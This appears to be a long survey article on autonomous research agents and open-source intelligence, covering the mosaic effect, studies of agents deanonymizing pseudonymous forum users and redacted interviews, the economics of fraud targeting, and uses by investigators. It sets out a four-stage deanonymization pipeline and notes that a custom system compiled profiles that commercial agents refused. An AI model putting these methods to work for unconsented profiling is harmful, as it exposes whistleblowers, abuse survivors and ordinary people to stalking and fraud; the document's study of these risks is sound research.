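# Autonomous web research agents and open-source intelligence: misuse, evidence of uplift and mitigations

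## What open-source intelligence is and what research agents add

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as news reports, company registers, court files, satellite images, social media posts and databases that anyone can pay to search. Journalists, police forces, companies, human-rights investigators and intelligence services all practice it, and so do stalkers, fraudsters and armed groups. Since about 2024, they have been able to hand parts of the work to research agents. A research agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses search and other tools and chooses its own next steps until it has answered a question. An agent that helps a reporter trace a company's owner can also help someone piece together a stranger's private life or research a firm's staff before breaking into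 its network. People disagree about how much agents add to what people with harmful aims could already do.

### Open information and the people who use it

In *The INT of First Resort*, the US intelligence agencies' strategy for 2024 to 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence that comes exclusively from public or commercial information and answers a specific need. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual for people who investigate war crimes and similar abuses, sets out in more detail what counts as open. The UN human rights office (OHCHR), which wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, counts information as open if any member of the public can observe, purchase or request it without special legal status or unauthorized access. A paid database qualifies if anyone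 may subscribe, but not if only police may. The definition excludes breaking into accounts and messaging people to draw information out of them. OHCHR treats leaked or hacked material that a third party has already posted as technically open, but warns that law and ethics may still restrict its use.

Raw material of this sort is only information. *The rise of open-source intelligence* (Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi, 2025) gives the example of photographs of destroyed tanks from the war in Ukraine. Someone who reposts such a photograph with a link to its source is passing on information. It becomes intelligence once an analyst has checked where it came from, worked out what it means and fitted it to the needs of a particular reader. Plenty of self-described OSINT skips these steps. For example, one account with more than 500,000 followers presented clouds and shadows over a desert as craters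 from Iranian missiles in Israel.

People use open sources for different reasons. Human-rights investigators often have no alternative, because governments refuse them entry and their mandates tend to come long after the events. Companies study competitors. Bellingcat, an investigative group outside government, used open sources to identify Russian military intelligence officers involved in the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. In BECID's May 2026 survey, *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists* (2026), journalists reported using OSINT tools to verify sources, trace images, check sanctions lists, locate photographs and look into individuals or organizations. The same techniques can be used for hostile purposes with little or no change. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi note that Hamas used them to help target Israeli forces, and that they make it easier to dox people, or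 deliberately publish their private information.

### The stages of the work

Suppose a video appears online that seems to show an attack on a hospital. An investigator first asks whether the attack happened at a particular place on a particular date. She then collects other copies of the video, posts from the same day and satellite images, and saves them before a platform takes them down. Next, she links the evidence, for example by matching a roofline in the video to one in a satellite image or connecting the uploader to other accounts. She assesses whether the footage is older than the caption claims and whether the uploader was there. Finally, she reports what she has established and how sure she is of it.

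The hardest part of this sequence has changed over time. *Defining Second Generation Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for the Defense Enterprise* (Williams and Blum, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US defense department, traces the American history to 1941, when the government set up a service to monitor Axis propaganda broadcasts. For the next half-century, the main work was obtaining foreign broadcasts and newspapers, for which the service eventually ran 20 bureaus around the world, and translating them. By 2018 most news was online and software could produce a fair first translation, but social media had added material that was harder to assess. A single post usually means little until somebody combines it with many others, and its author may be lying about who or where they are. Williams and Blum write that it is fairly straightforward to judge the credibility of a newspaper or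 a government document, but extremely difficult to judge that of a social media post. They also cite Arthur Hulnick, a former CIA officer, on how analysts must spend much of their time separating reliable material from unreliable.

Before AI, then, linking and assessing took the most skilled labor, and far fewer people could interpret public material well than could obtain it. The evidence for this is professional judgment. Williams and Blum say that they lacked the resources to compare labor hours systematically and that colleagues would dispute their ratings. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi reached a similar view after reviewing the academic literature and testing their conclusions on 15 security experts. They argue that good OSINT depends on subject knowledge and long familiarity with sources, so they reject the popular claim that the abundance of public data is "democratising intelligence".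 ODNI likewise expects to keep needing officers who know the relevant languages and cultures.

### What a research agent does differently

A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. A chatbot without tools answers from its training and what the user has typed. A scripted OSINT tool follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, such as copying the same fields from the same website every night. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, describes these older tools as predictable but inflexible. Each one sped up a single stage, and a human analyst had to carry the results from one stage to the next.

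Research agents take over much of that work. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a minimal formal description of an agent, which can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, while a fetch returns the page itself. The agent alternates between searching and fetching to collect evidence, then writes its report from that evidence. Commercial systems have more tools, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), their designs are converging on the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

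Unlike a script, a research agent can update its search in response to what it finds. Suppose it is asked who designed the bridge in an old photograph. It finds a local history page in Portuguese that names an engineering firm. It looks up the firm, learns that a rival bought it in the 1960s, and searches the rival's archive, where an annual report names the engineer. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and the pages did not need to share a layout. Retrieval-augmented generation is a simpler technique in which a model looks up some passages and answers from them. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, places it at the start of a progression in which systems gain first a wider choice of tools and then the ability to produce full reports.

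Google released a research agent in 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that its agent does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. This was a vendor's claim on launch day, but it is hard to doubt that the agent is faster, because software reads faster than people do and the same model reads dozens of languages.

The quality of the agents' judgment is less certain. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, examined about 1,000 reports by mainstream agents and found that the agents generally understood the task but had trouble integrating evidence, verifying it, and revising a plan when reasoning went wrong. Those agents are now a year old, so the findings may be out of date, and research on OSINT itself offers little to update them. Palmieri and colleagues found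 many studies of collection and analysis but few of verification or reporting. Of the 48 papers they coded in full, only one measured how often an OSINT system hallucinated (stated invented things as fact). The rate was 4%, under favorable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The published evidence is therefore thinnest on assessment, one of the two stages where human skill mattered most.

That weakness probably matters more for some tasks than others. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* distinguishes looking up a hard-to-find fact from reconciling many sources into a consistent report. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account is more like looking up a fact, because there is one right answer and often a quick way to check a candidate. Compiling a full profile of someone's habits and associates is more like writing a report, and an error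 in it can go unnoticed.

None of this requires the model to have memorized anything about the person. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two risks. The older worry is that models leak personal details from their training data. The other is that someone uses a model's reasoning to infer private facts from public posts, and removing a person's details from the training data does nothing to address that risk.

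### Aggregation

Agents bear on privacy mainly through aggregation: combining scattered facts, each harmless alone, into a profile that reveals more than any of them. The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a city of one million people and a resident who posts under a pseudonym. Over several years she lets slip three things about herself. One in 100 residents shares the first, one in 200 the second and one in 50 the third, and the traits are independent, so that having one makes a person no likelier to have another. The first trait leaves 10,000 people. The second cuts them to 50, and the third to one:

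1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1

"One" here is an average, and it slightly overstates how precise the search is. The poster is already one match, and the same arithmetic predicts about one more among the other 999,999 residents, so the chance that nobody else fits is only about 37%. A fourth independent trait, shared by one person in 20, raises that chance to about 95%. Real traits also tend to overlap (many people who mention night shifts also mention hospitals), and overlapping traits narrow the field less than the multiplication suggests. A single mistaken trait removes the right person from the list. Even with those limits, a handful of ordinary details can rule out most of the residents.

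Intelligence analysts have long called this the mosaic theory, in which pieces of information that reveal little separately become significant when combined. OHCHR warns investigators of a similar "mosaic effect" in public data, where combining enough data sets can expose the people in them, even if the data is anonymized. It says investigators should collect only what a stated purpose requires and should generally prefer selecting items by hand to automated bulk collection. Someone compiling a dossier on an ex-partner is not bound by this guidance.

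Well before language models existed, computer scientists showed that combining a few ordinary facts can identify a person. The best-known result is Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. With 365 birthdays, about 80 birth years and two sexes, there are some 58,000 combinations, while an average ZIP code has roughly ten thousand residents, so most of them share their combination with no one else there. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) covers this result and a later one by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone data set.

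Even when a record is unique in a data set, someone still has to match it to a known person to identify whose it is. This is called deanonymization. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did it with film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names for a competition. Some of the same customers had also rated films under public profiles on the film database IMDb. The researchers' method scored how closely the ratings in each public profile resembled those in an anonymous record and chose the closest match, or made no guess if even that score was too low. A few film preferences could be enough to link a profile to a record.

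The method requires structured data. Both datasets were lists of films and scores, so a computer could compare them directly. Ordinary posts lack that structure. Someone's jokes about the local buses, a complaint about a former employer and a habit of never using capital letters may identify them just as surely, but until recently a person had to read the posts, notice the clues and decide what they implied. Lermen and colleagues say this is why pseudonymous accounts mostly stayed anonymous through two decades of deanonymization research. An attacker needed either structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, and investigators reserved that time for valuable targets.

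### Practical obscurity, and how to measure its loss

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are public but take too much effort to find and combine. It has never been a legal right or a technical safeguard, and it has always been weaker for famous people and for anyone with a determined enemy. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have ended this protection for pseudonymous users, a claim that takes three measures to test.

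Precision is the share of an investigator's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom she correctly identifies. If she could in principle identify the owners of 200 pseudonymous accounts, and she names 80 of them and gets 72 right, her precision is 72/80, or 90%, and her recall is 72/200, or 36%. She can usually trade one for the other. For example, guessing only when she is nearly certain raises precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on which accounts she starts with. If most belong to people who don't appear in the records she is searching, most of her guesses will be wrong unless she is very good at declining to guess.

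Which measure matters depends on who is using the results. A court needs very high precision. A fraudster who writes to thousands of people can tolerate being wrong about most of them. A mob can also tolerate errors, because they harm someone else. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi report that when online sleuths tried to name rioters from the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, at least one person was misidentified and publicly harassed.

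The third measure is uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other means available to them, such as search engines, people-search sites that sell addresses, and private detectives. An agent that finds a home address in five minutes gives almost no uplift to someone who could have bought the address for a small fee, but a lot to someone who would otherwise have had to read ten years of posts in a language they do not speak. The agent's precision and recall could be the same in both cases, so a high score on a deanonymization test is not enough to establish uplift. Establishing it requires a comparison with what the same person would have managed without the agent.

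## Three views of what agents change

People who study research agents disagree mainly about that comparison. Some privacy and security researchers hold that the effort of piecing facts together used to protect most people, and that agents have removed most of that effort. OpenAI's investigators examined the accounts they banned in 2025 and saw people doing what they had always done, only faster. Journalists and human-rights groups add that they need the same abilities for good purposes, and that rules meant to stop stalkers can block their work too. These views are compatible, but people disagree about how much weight each deserves and therefore how tightly to restrict the agents.

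### The cost argument

The argument starts with the personal data that anyone can already read on public forums or buy. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that the US government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Federal law puts few limits on what the government may do with these records, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). Agencies bought such records before they had language models, and civil rights groups and Democratic members of Congress objected. These critics now fear that the models will allow surveillance at a speed and scale that agencies could not manage before, The Spokesman-Review reported in March 2026.

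Most people went unexamined even though so much data was for sale. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) attributes this to the demands of targeting, in which intelligence officers identify a person of interest and then locate them. The work is slow and takes scarce specialists. The company concludes that much of what protects people from it "is not secrecy so much as cost". The data is free online, cheap to buy or already in the hands of a hostile intelligence service, but an analyst's hours of searching and matching were expensive. This fits Williams and Blum's account of how analysts spent their time before AI.

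Agents supply those hours. Lermen and colleagues think that models use the same clues a skilled investigator would find, but at a lower price. In their experiments, web-searching agents cost between $1 and $4 a profile. Models also take less time. In one of Anthropic's tests, on simulated social media posts, a model took about 11 minutes to assess a file that a person would need two and a half hours just to read.

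The fullest source on the last step, the change in who is worth attacking, is *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025). They divide attackers into those who go deep, such as a gang that spends weeks on one bank, and those who go wide, such as a gang that sends the same clumsy letter to a million people and profits from the few who answer. Almost nobody has managed both, because fitting an attack to its victim takes human effort, which is limited. Ordinary people have therefore had little reason to fear a well-resourced attacker who has studied them personally. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make such attacks on ordinary people worthwhile.

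They start from a simple equation for an attacker who wants money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack

They wrote it for software flaws, where most of the cost comes once, at the start. Researching people is different because the cost comes again with every target. An attacker breaks even on a target when the chance of success times the takings equals the cost of the research, so the smallest haul worth pursuing is

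smallest worthwhile haul = research cost per target ÷ chance of success

Suppose a fraudster pays an assistant $30 an hour to research targets, each target takes two hours, and one tailored approach in 100 works. The research costs $60 per target, so he needs $6,000 from each success to cover it, and he will look for business owners and people with large savings. If an agent does the same research for $2, he needs only $200, which he could take from nearly anyone with a bank account. The figures are invented, but the amount he needs from each victim always falls in proportion to the cost of research, as long as the chance of success stays the same. If research becomes 30 times cheaper, people who are 30 times poorer become worth targeting.

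A fraudster can tolerate many of a model's mistakes, but they cut his profit by a larger share than his revenue, because he pays for failed attempts too. Carlini and colleagues write that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model imagined something, the attacker loses a tenth of the value. That is correct for revenue. Suppose the fraudster with the $2 agent gets $300 from each success and expects $3 in revenue per target, leaving $1 in profit. If errors cut his revenue by a tenth, to $2.70, his profit falls by 30%, to 70 cents. Errors therefore most protect people who are barely worth attacking, who are also the people newly exposed under the cost argument. This protection lasts only while research costs something, and prices are falling. In Carlini and colleagues' test of finding sensitive details in text, GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, for a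 hundredth of the price.

Beyond fraud, Lermen and colleagues expect governments to link dissidents' and journalists' anonymous accounts to their names, and companies to connect forum posts to customer records for advertising. People who depend on a pseudonym, such as whistleblowers and survivors of abuse, have the most to lose. They have few easy ways to protect themselves, because years of their old posts are already public and they would have to give up what they joined a forum for if they stopped posting.

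Proponents of the cost argument disagree about how much it applies to states. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that a government that wants to break into something already has all the staff it needs, so the models of the day would add little. Anthropic, writing 16 months later, expects gains both for small groups that could never do this work before and for well-resourced groups that hold more data than their analysts can get through. Anthropic's view seems more accurate for surveillance. A security service can assign ten officers to one dissident but not to each of a million citizens, so labor limits even a rich state that wants to watch everybody.

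Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it might appear. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich helped write both research papers, and Carlini lists Anthropic as his employer in both. Anthropic also sells the models whose capabilities it describes, though it has little commercial reason to advertise them as tools for stalking people.

The argument is also weaker for the many attackers who don't weigh effort against reward. A man obsessed with a former partner will give up every weekend without pay, and he already knows her friends, employer and habits, so the price of an analyst's time never protected her. An agent might still help him by supplying skill he lacks, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Even for fraudsters, research may not be the main constraint, because they still have to win the victim's trust and get the money out without a bank's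 fraud department stopping them. If those steps limit how many people they can rob, cheaper research will affect their choice of victims more than the number of victims.

### The "old playbooks" argument

Unlike academic researchers, OpenAI can see what people with bad intentions type into its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its October 2025 threat report, looks back on more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. In announcing the report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

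In its full report, OpenAI described very different groups fitting AI into their existing workflows, and did not find them building new workflows around AI. A scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes. Hackers wanted help debugging code and wording emails. In each hacking case, OpenAI checked whether the model had given the group anything it could not have found in public sources, and found no evidence that it had. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly got help with tasks that look innocent by themselves.

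People who take this view can also point out that, before agents existed, brokers were selling addresses and location records, and free programs were collecting public information about a person or company from dozens of sites at once. Lin, Pi and colleagues note in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that those programs do not produce a finished profile. On this view, an agent automates the last part of a process that software had been taking over for years.

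The results still need checking. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, on the models' rapid improvement at working out where and when someone took a photograph. Higgins compared using them to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which he called "just the same job done quicker", and said the cook still has to look at the egg whites at the end. His colleagues reached a similar conclusion 18 months later with far stronger models. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports that the best models placed more than half of 52 unpublished photographs within 25 kilometers of the right location, sometimes faster than a person could, but that none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

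An early mistake can also lead to later ones. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* gives an example from 2025, when the chatbot Grok mistook a picture of floods in Spain for one of Venice. Models that got the place wrong often then got the date and the photographer wrong too. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern is worth remembering because an agent that bases each step on the last has many chances to build on a mistake.

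Tests can also overstate what models can do. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two studies of language models in cybersecurity. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. In the other, models had to do the work of an analyst by sorting incoming material, searching for context and writing a report, and none did acceptable work on the harder parts. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, models should collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

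The need for a human check is less reassuring than it first seems, because checking an answer is usually much quicker than finding one. Suppose the fraudster's assistant spends five minutes confirming that the agent has the right person. At $30 an hour, that adds $2.50, so the research now costs $4.50 instead of $60. Someone who only wants to know which town a person has moved to also needs less precision than Bellingcat, which needs the exact street.

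More importantly, OpenAI asked whether misusers gained a "novel capability", meaning something otherwise out of reach, and that test cannot detect a fall in price, however large. Lermen and colleagues don't claim a new capability either, so both could be right, since agents may change who is at risk without adding new methods.

With $60,000 a year, the fraudster can pay for 2,000 hours of manual research, which covers 1,000 people chosen with some care. At $2 a person, an agent can cover 30,000 people for the same money, and most of them are people he would never have picked. Each search still uses existing methods. Higgins's comparison to a whisk fits an investigator who was going to do the job anyway, but it leaves out the people whom nobody would otherwise have bothered to investigate.

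Some evidence suggests that counting methods is the wrong way to look for change, though it comes from hacking rather than from researching people. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The group they judged most dangerous used 30 standard techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. It differed in using an agent that linked the techniques together and decided what to do next with little human help. Anthropic chose which accounts to study and devised the risk score, so the ranking partly reflects its own judgment.

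This reply shows that agents could put many more people at risk, but not whether anyone has used them that way. OpenAI's investigators looked for new kinds of abuse and reported what they found. They did notice one group looking into whether another company's model could build lists of phishing targets automatically, but could not tell whether the group went ahead. Their statement is also 14 months old, covers only the misuse that OpenAI caught, and describes how people used 2025 models. Although it is good evidence about that period, it is weak evidence about the end of 2026.

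### What investigators and defenders gain

The person running the agent is very often someone like a reporter, though both arguments so far treat that person as a threat. Di Salvo (2026) recounts in *Turning OSINV inside the machine* how open-source investigators and journalists have spent a decade turning public data into evidence of war crimes, environmental damage and human-rights abuses, and have recently begun to investigate bot networks and the AI systems that mass-produce deception.

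Open-source investigation matters most where witnesses cannot speak. The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop and the help of AI* (2026) describes the digital investigators at Human Rights Watch on the first day of the joint US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Reports said that an attack on a primary school in the south of the country had killed hundreds of people. False claims were spreading online, and the Iranian authorities' restrictions made it dangerous for witnesses to talk. Online posts were one of the few ways to find out what had happened.

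Wars usually produce far too much of this material. Channels on the messaging app Telegram carry thousands of videos, pictures and messages, and keyword searches miss posts that use slang or contain typing errors. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* summarizes a method that Bellingcat published in June 2026. A model reads each post and estimates the probability that it contains evidence of harm to civilians. Investigators then start with the most likely posts and verify those themselves, which also spares them from viewing a lot of gruesome footage needlessly. This sorting program is much simpler than a research agent, but it addresses the same shortage of skilled hours that the cost argument describes.

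Other investigators give the model a larger role. In Bellingcat's talk *Using AI In Investigations* (2026), Craig Silverman, a journalist who trains others in OSINT, explained how he uses Claude as a research assistant. He discussed his investigation of a North Korean scam in which fake recruiters tried to get new hires to download malware, and warned about the risks of using a model for research this way. Postma and Ramalho report that Bellingcat is developing its own tools for agents, which helped agents locate photographs better in early tests.

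The boldest version of the case is that agents help the weak more than the strong. Gladstein (2026) makes it in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, written for the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which trains activists to use agents. He says that dissidents can now do in minutes or hours what used to take weeks or months, and for ten or a hundred dollars, a thousandth of the former cost. HRF's version of the essay adds that dictators already employ investigators, publicists and designers, while dissident groups usually have none, so an agent adds much more to what a small group can do than to what a dictator can do.

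This argument has some merit, but Gladstein doesn't measure the effect, and his most detailed example is office work. A Turkish democracy group drafts its annual and donor reports with an AI that has read its meeting notes. His reasoning also applies to misuse. If agents help most where people had no investigators before, they help the lone stalker and the small fraud ring for the same reason that they help the dissident. This is the cost argument again, with a more sympathetic example. It doesn't show whether the effect is good on balance, because that depends on what all the people who could never afford an investigator want to find out.

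Gladstein's essay raises a harder problem for anyone who wants providers to police their models. A provider can read what an activist types, and a government may be able to force it to hand over the text or close the account. HRF therefore lets activists choose a service designed so that its operator cannot read their messages, and it wants open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, to become the standard. The same privacy would hide a stalker's requests from the provider. Gladstein also thinks the latest open-weight models already do everything an activist needs. If so, they are probably good enough for many of the people who threaten activists, and a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude would stop only those who don't try another model.

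Someone who has left a violent partner, or is about to take a job that attracts threats, also has good reason to run such a search on herself and find out what a stranger could learn. Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a system to do this and tested it only on members of their own team. Given a person's name, it compiled a profile with a source for each claim. It uncovered no secrets, but the team was troubled by how little it now took to gather the information in one place. They also found that Claude and ChatGPT's research agent often refused to compile a profile of a person when asked directly, while their own system did so without difficulty.

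This is a small result, because the subjects were the researchers themselves, whose publications and university pages make them easy to look up, and the paper describes its findings as qualitative. It does show that a blanket refusal turns away people who want to check their own exposure, while anyone with the skill to build a system like the researchers' can still get a dossier. The provider still has a fair reason to refuse, because it sees only a name and a request and cannot tell whether the person asking is the person named or her former husband.

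Security staff have a similar need, since a company that wants to know what an attacker could learn about its employees has to run much the same search as the attacker. A university about to publish interviews with the names removed has to do this too. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether an agent can identify the people in a data set before releasing it, because they can't take the data back afterward. OpenAI reasons similarly in its cybersecurity action plan that criminals will use whatever tools exist, so the best defense is to equip trusted defenders faster than criminals can adapt.

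Ordinary users defend themselves as well. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. The ratio is a poor measure of the balance of harm, because one scammer's session can produce messages for thousands of people, while a person who asks about a suspicious text protects only themselves. Still, given that ratio, a provider that blocked every conversation that seemed to be about a scam could easily turn away more potential victims than criminals.

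Much of the misuse that OpenAI finds involves requests that look innocent individually, such as translating a message or building a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns in an account's behavior over time rather than judging each request alone. Guru and colleagues describe a verification program that Anthropic has added so that security professionals can keep using its models for tasks that both attackers and defenders do. Verification suits a security firm with a registered office and a client list much better than a dissident, who may have excellent reasons not to tell an American company who she is. A woman searching for her own address would at least need some way to prove that it is hers.

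### The four disputed questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to strangers a society should accept so that investigators can work freely. But much of it is about four questions of fact.

1. How accurate and how cheap are agents? The cost argument needs them to be both at once, and on people who took some trouble to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues concede that the accounts they tested may have been easier than most, because their owners had often revealed who they were. If accuracy collapses on more careful people, or if each success takes hours of human checking, practical obscurity has survived better than they think.

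2. What have misusers actually done? If they still mostly polish emails and fix code, then OpenAI's description from 2025 holds. It would start to fail if investigators found people using agents to profile large numbers of strangers, or to pick victims whom nobody would have researched by hand.

3. How much did AI add? This is the question of uplift, and cases of misuse cannot settle it by themselves. The answer may well differ between a government, a fraud ring and a jealous ex-husband.

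4. Do controls work, and whom do they stop? Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block deanonymization, since the separate requests involved can look like ordinary summarizing and searching. OpenAI's attention to patterns of behavior is one attempt at an answer. Those who defend beneficial OSINT would want any such control judged by two counts: how many harmful searches it prevents, and how many reporters, researchers and frightened people it turns away.

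## How accurately agents identify and profile strangers

Researchers have tested agents on identification and profiling. In identification, the agent starts from an anonymous account or interview and has to name the person behind it. In profiling, it collects or infers facts about someone whose name it may already have. A stalker who knows his target needs only profiling, while a government hunting an anonymous critic needs identification first. Agents do both tasks cheaply. Their accuracy depends heavily on whom researchers tested them on and what counted as a right answer.

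### Naming the person behind an account

Researchers can't check whether an agent has correctly identified the owner of a truly anonymous account, because they don't know who the owner is. Lermen and colleagues therefore used the accounts of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed details that pointed directly to them, such as names, handles and personal websites, but kept broader clues, such as universities and hobbies. An agent with web search then had to identify each person or decline to answer.

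The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86 (the published counts leave one person out). Its recall was therefore 67% and its precision 90%. Failed attempts cost $1 to $4 too, so a correct identification cost somewhat more:

cost per correct identification = cost per attempt × attempts ÷ correct identifications

The 338 attempts produced 226 correct identifications, at a cost of about $1.50 to $6 each. Someone using the results would not know which 25 of the 251 names were wrong. Paying an assistant $30 an hour to spend five minutes checking each name would add about $2.80 per correct identification, for a total of roughly $4.30 to $8.80.

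Lermen and colleagues didn't have a human investigator try the same task, so nobody knows how many of the 338 a person would have found.

Identifying people costs more when they reveal less. In one of two smaller tests on Reddit, the agent correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified five, a precision of 72%. In the other, it correctly identified only nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice in software engineering, and misidentified one. Without details of their employers and projects, many of these people had left little but generic remarks about programming. At $1 to $4 an attempt, each correct identification in this group cost $4 to $16. Identifying people who were trying to hide would probably cost even more.

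### Redacted interviews

A data set that Anthropic published in December 2025 comes closer to real anonymity. It contains 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI, about how people use AI at work, with names and other identifying details removed. The 125 scientists interviewed are the most exposed, because they describe research that they also publish under their own names.

Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11 people. The team compared each person with the corresponding interview, found contradictions in two cases and judged the other nine correct. They acknowledge that a human reader decided what counted as a match and that nobody can fully verify the result.

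In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a different agent and confirmed the identities of six scientists. They counted a case only when several clues in the interview and outside evidence supported the same name. They can't tell whether these are the same six people Li identified, because neither team disclosed the names.

The agent also identified ten people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, but the researchers had picked histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. It identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations, and that identification is easier to trust than the others because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people whom the researchers knew.

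Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who are not scientists. They reran the promising cases up to four times and accepted a match only if the agent named the same person at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The agent had initially named someone in 72 interviews, but only 42 of those names met the threshold (the remaining match came from a less direct method). Some of the 43 may still be wrong, since an agent can repeat its own mistake.

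Wen and Li had a model write interviews based on 822 real people, so they would know the correct identity behind each one. These people had answered questions from the public on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. Each interview hinted at facts from those pages without naming the person. Thirty evaluators tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

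Fifteen setups with different models and settings then tried to identify the subjects. The best five scored between 47% and 48%. Two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

The models could suggest several names for one interview, and most of their suggestions were wrong, but their confidence ratings separated the good guesses from the bad ones quite well. In the six strongest setups, between 18% and 45% of all guesses were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those the model marked as high confidence. Kimi K3 still gave high-confidence answers for 39% of the interviews. The risk is therefore greater than the overall score suggests, because someone searching in bulk can discard the doubtful names and lose little.

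Results varied by occupation, with the setups confidently and correctly naming 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications all appear in public indexes and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

Some of the success came from memory. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects. Many of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, and the models had presumably come across some of them in training. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash had web search, they often put the right name into a query before any search result had mentioned it, and used the search only to confirm a guess. Hiding the relevant web pages from an agent would therefore protect only some of the people who have some public profile.

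For everyone else, the difficulty is finding the right page. When a page naming the subject appeared in the search results, the models identified the subject correctly 91% of the time. But even the best setup found such a page for only 53% of the subjects.

Newer models are much better at identifying people. Wen and Li compared 12 of the setups on 143 interviews that at least one of them had solved. GPT-4.1 mini, a budget model from April 2025, identified 42% of the subjects with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The sample excludes everyone whom no model could find, so the gap between the two models is more informative than the 95% figure.

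### Finding one account among thousands

When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes and how much the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed collection of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners each had an account in the collection. Unlike the first test, this one started with a known person and looked for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might do to find out what a target writes under another name.

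The system works in four stages:

- Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a short biography.
- Search: software converts each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
- Reason: stronger models read the shortlist and pick the likeliest match, or none.
- Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match and keeps only those above a threshold.

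The researchers compared this with an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method, setting the threshold so that 99% of each method's answers were correct (99% precision). The classical method found 0.1% of the accounts. Extract and Search found 4.4%, and adding the Reason stage raised this to 45.1%. At 90% precision, the Reason stage made less difference, raising the share found from 26% to 54%. Careful reading of the shortlist therefore helps most when errors must be rare. Search narrows the field well, but it often doesn't rank the right account first, and its similarity scores are a poor guide to which matches to trust.

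This test can't measure the value of the Calibrate stage on its own, because the model that does the reasoning also produces the confidence score. In a separate test on Reddit, the system ranked its proposed matches by comparing them in pairs, and the Reason and Calibrate stages together doubled recall at 99% precision, to about a third of users.

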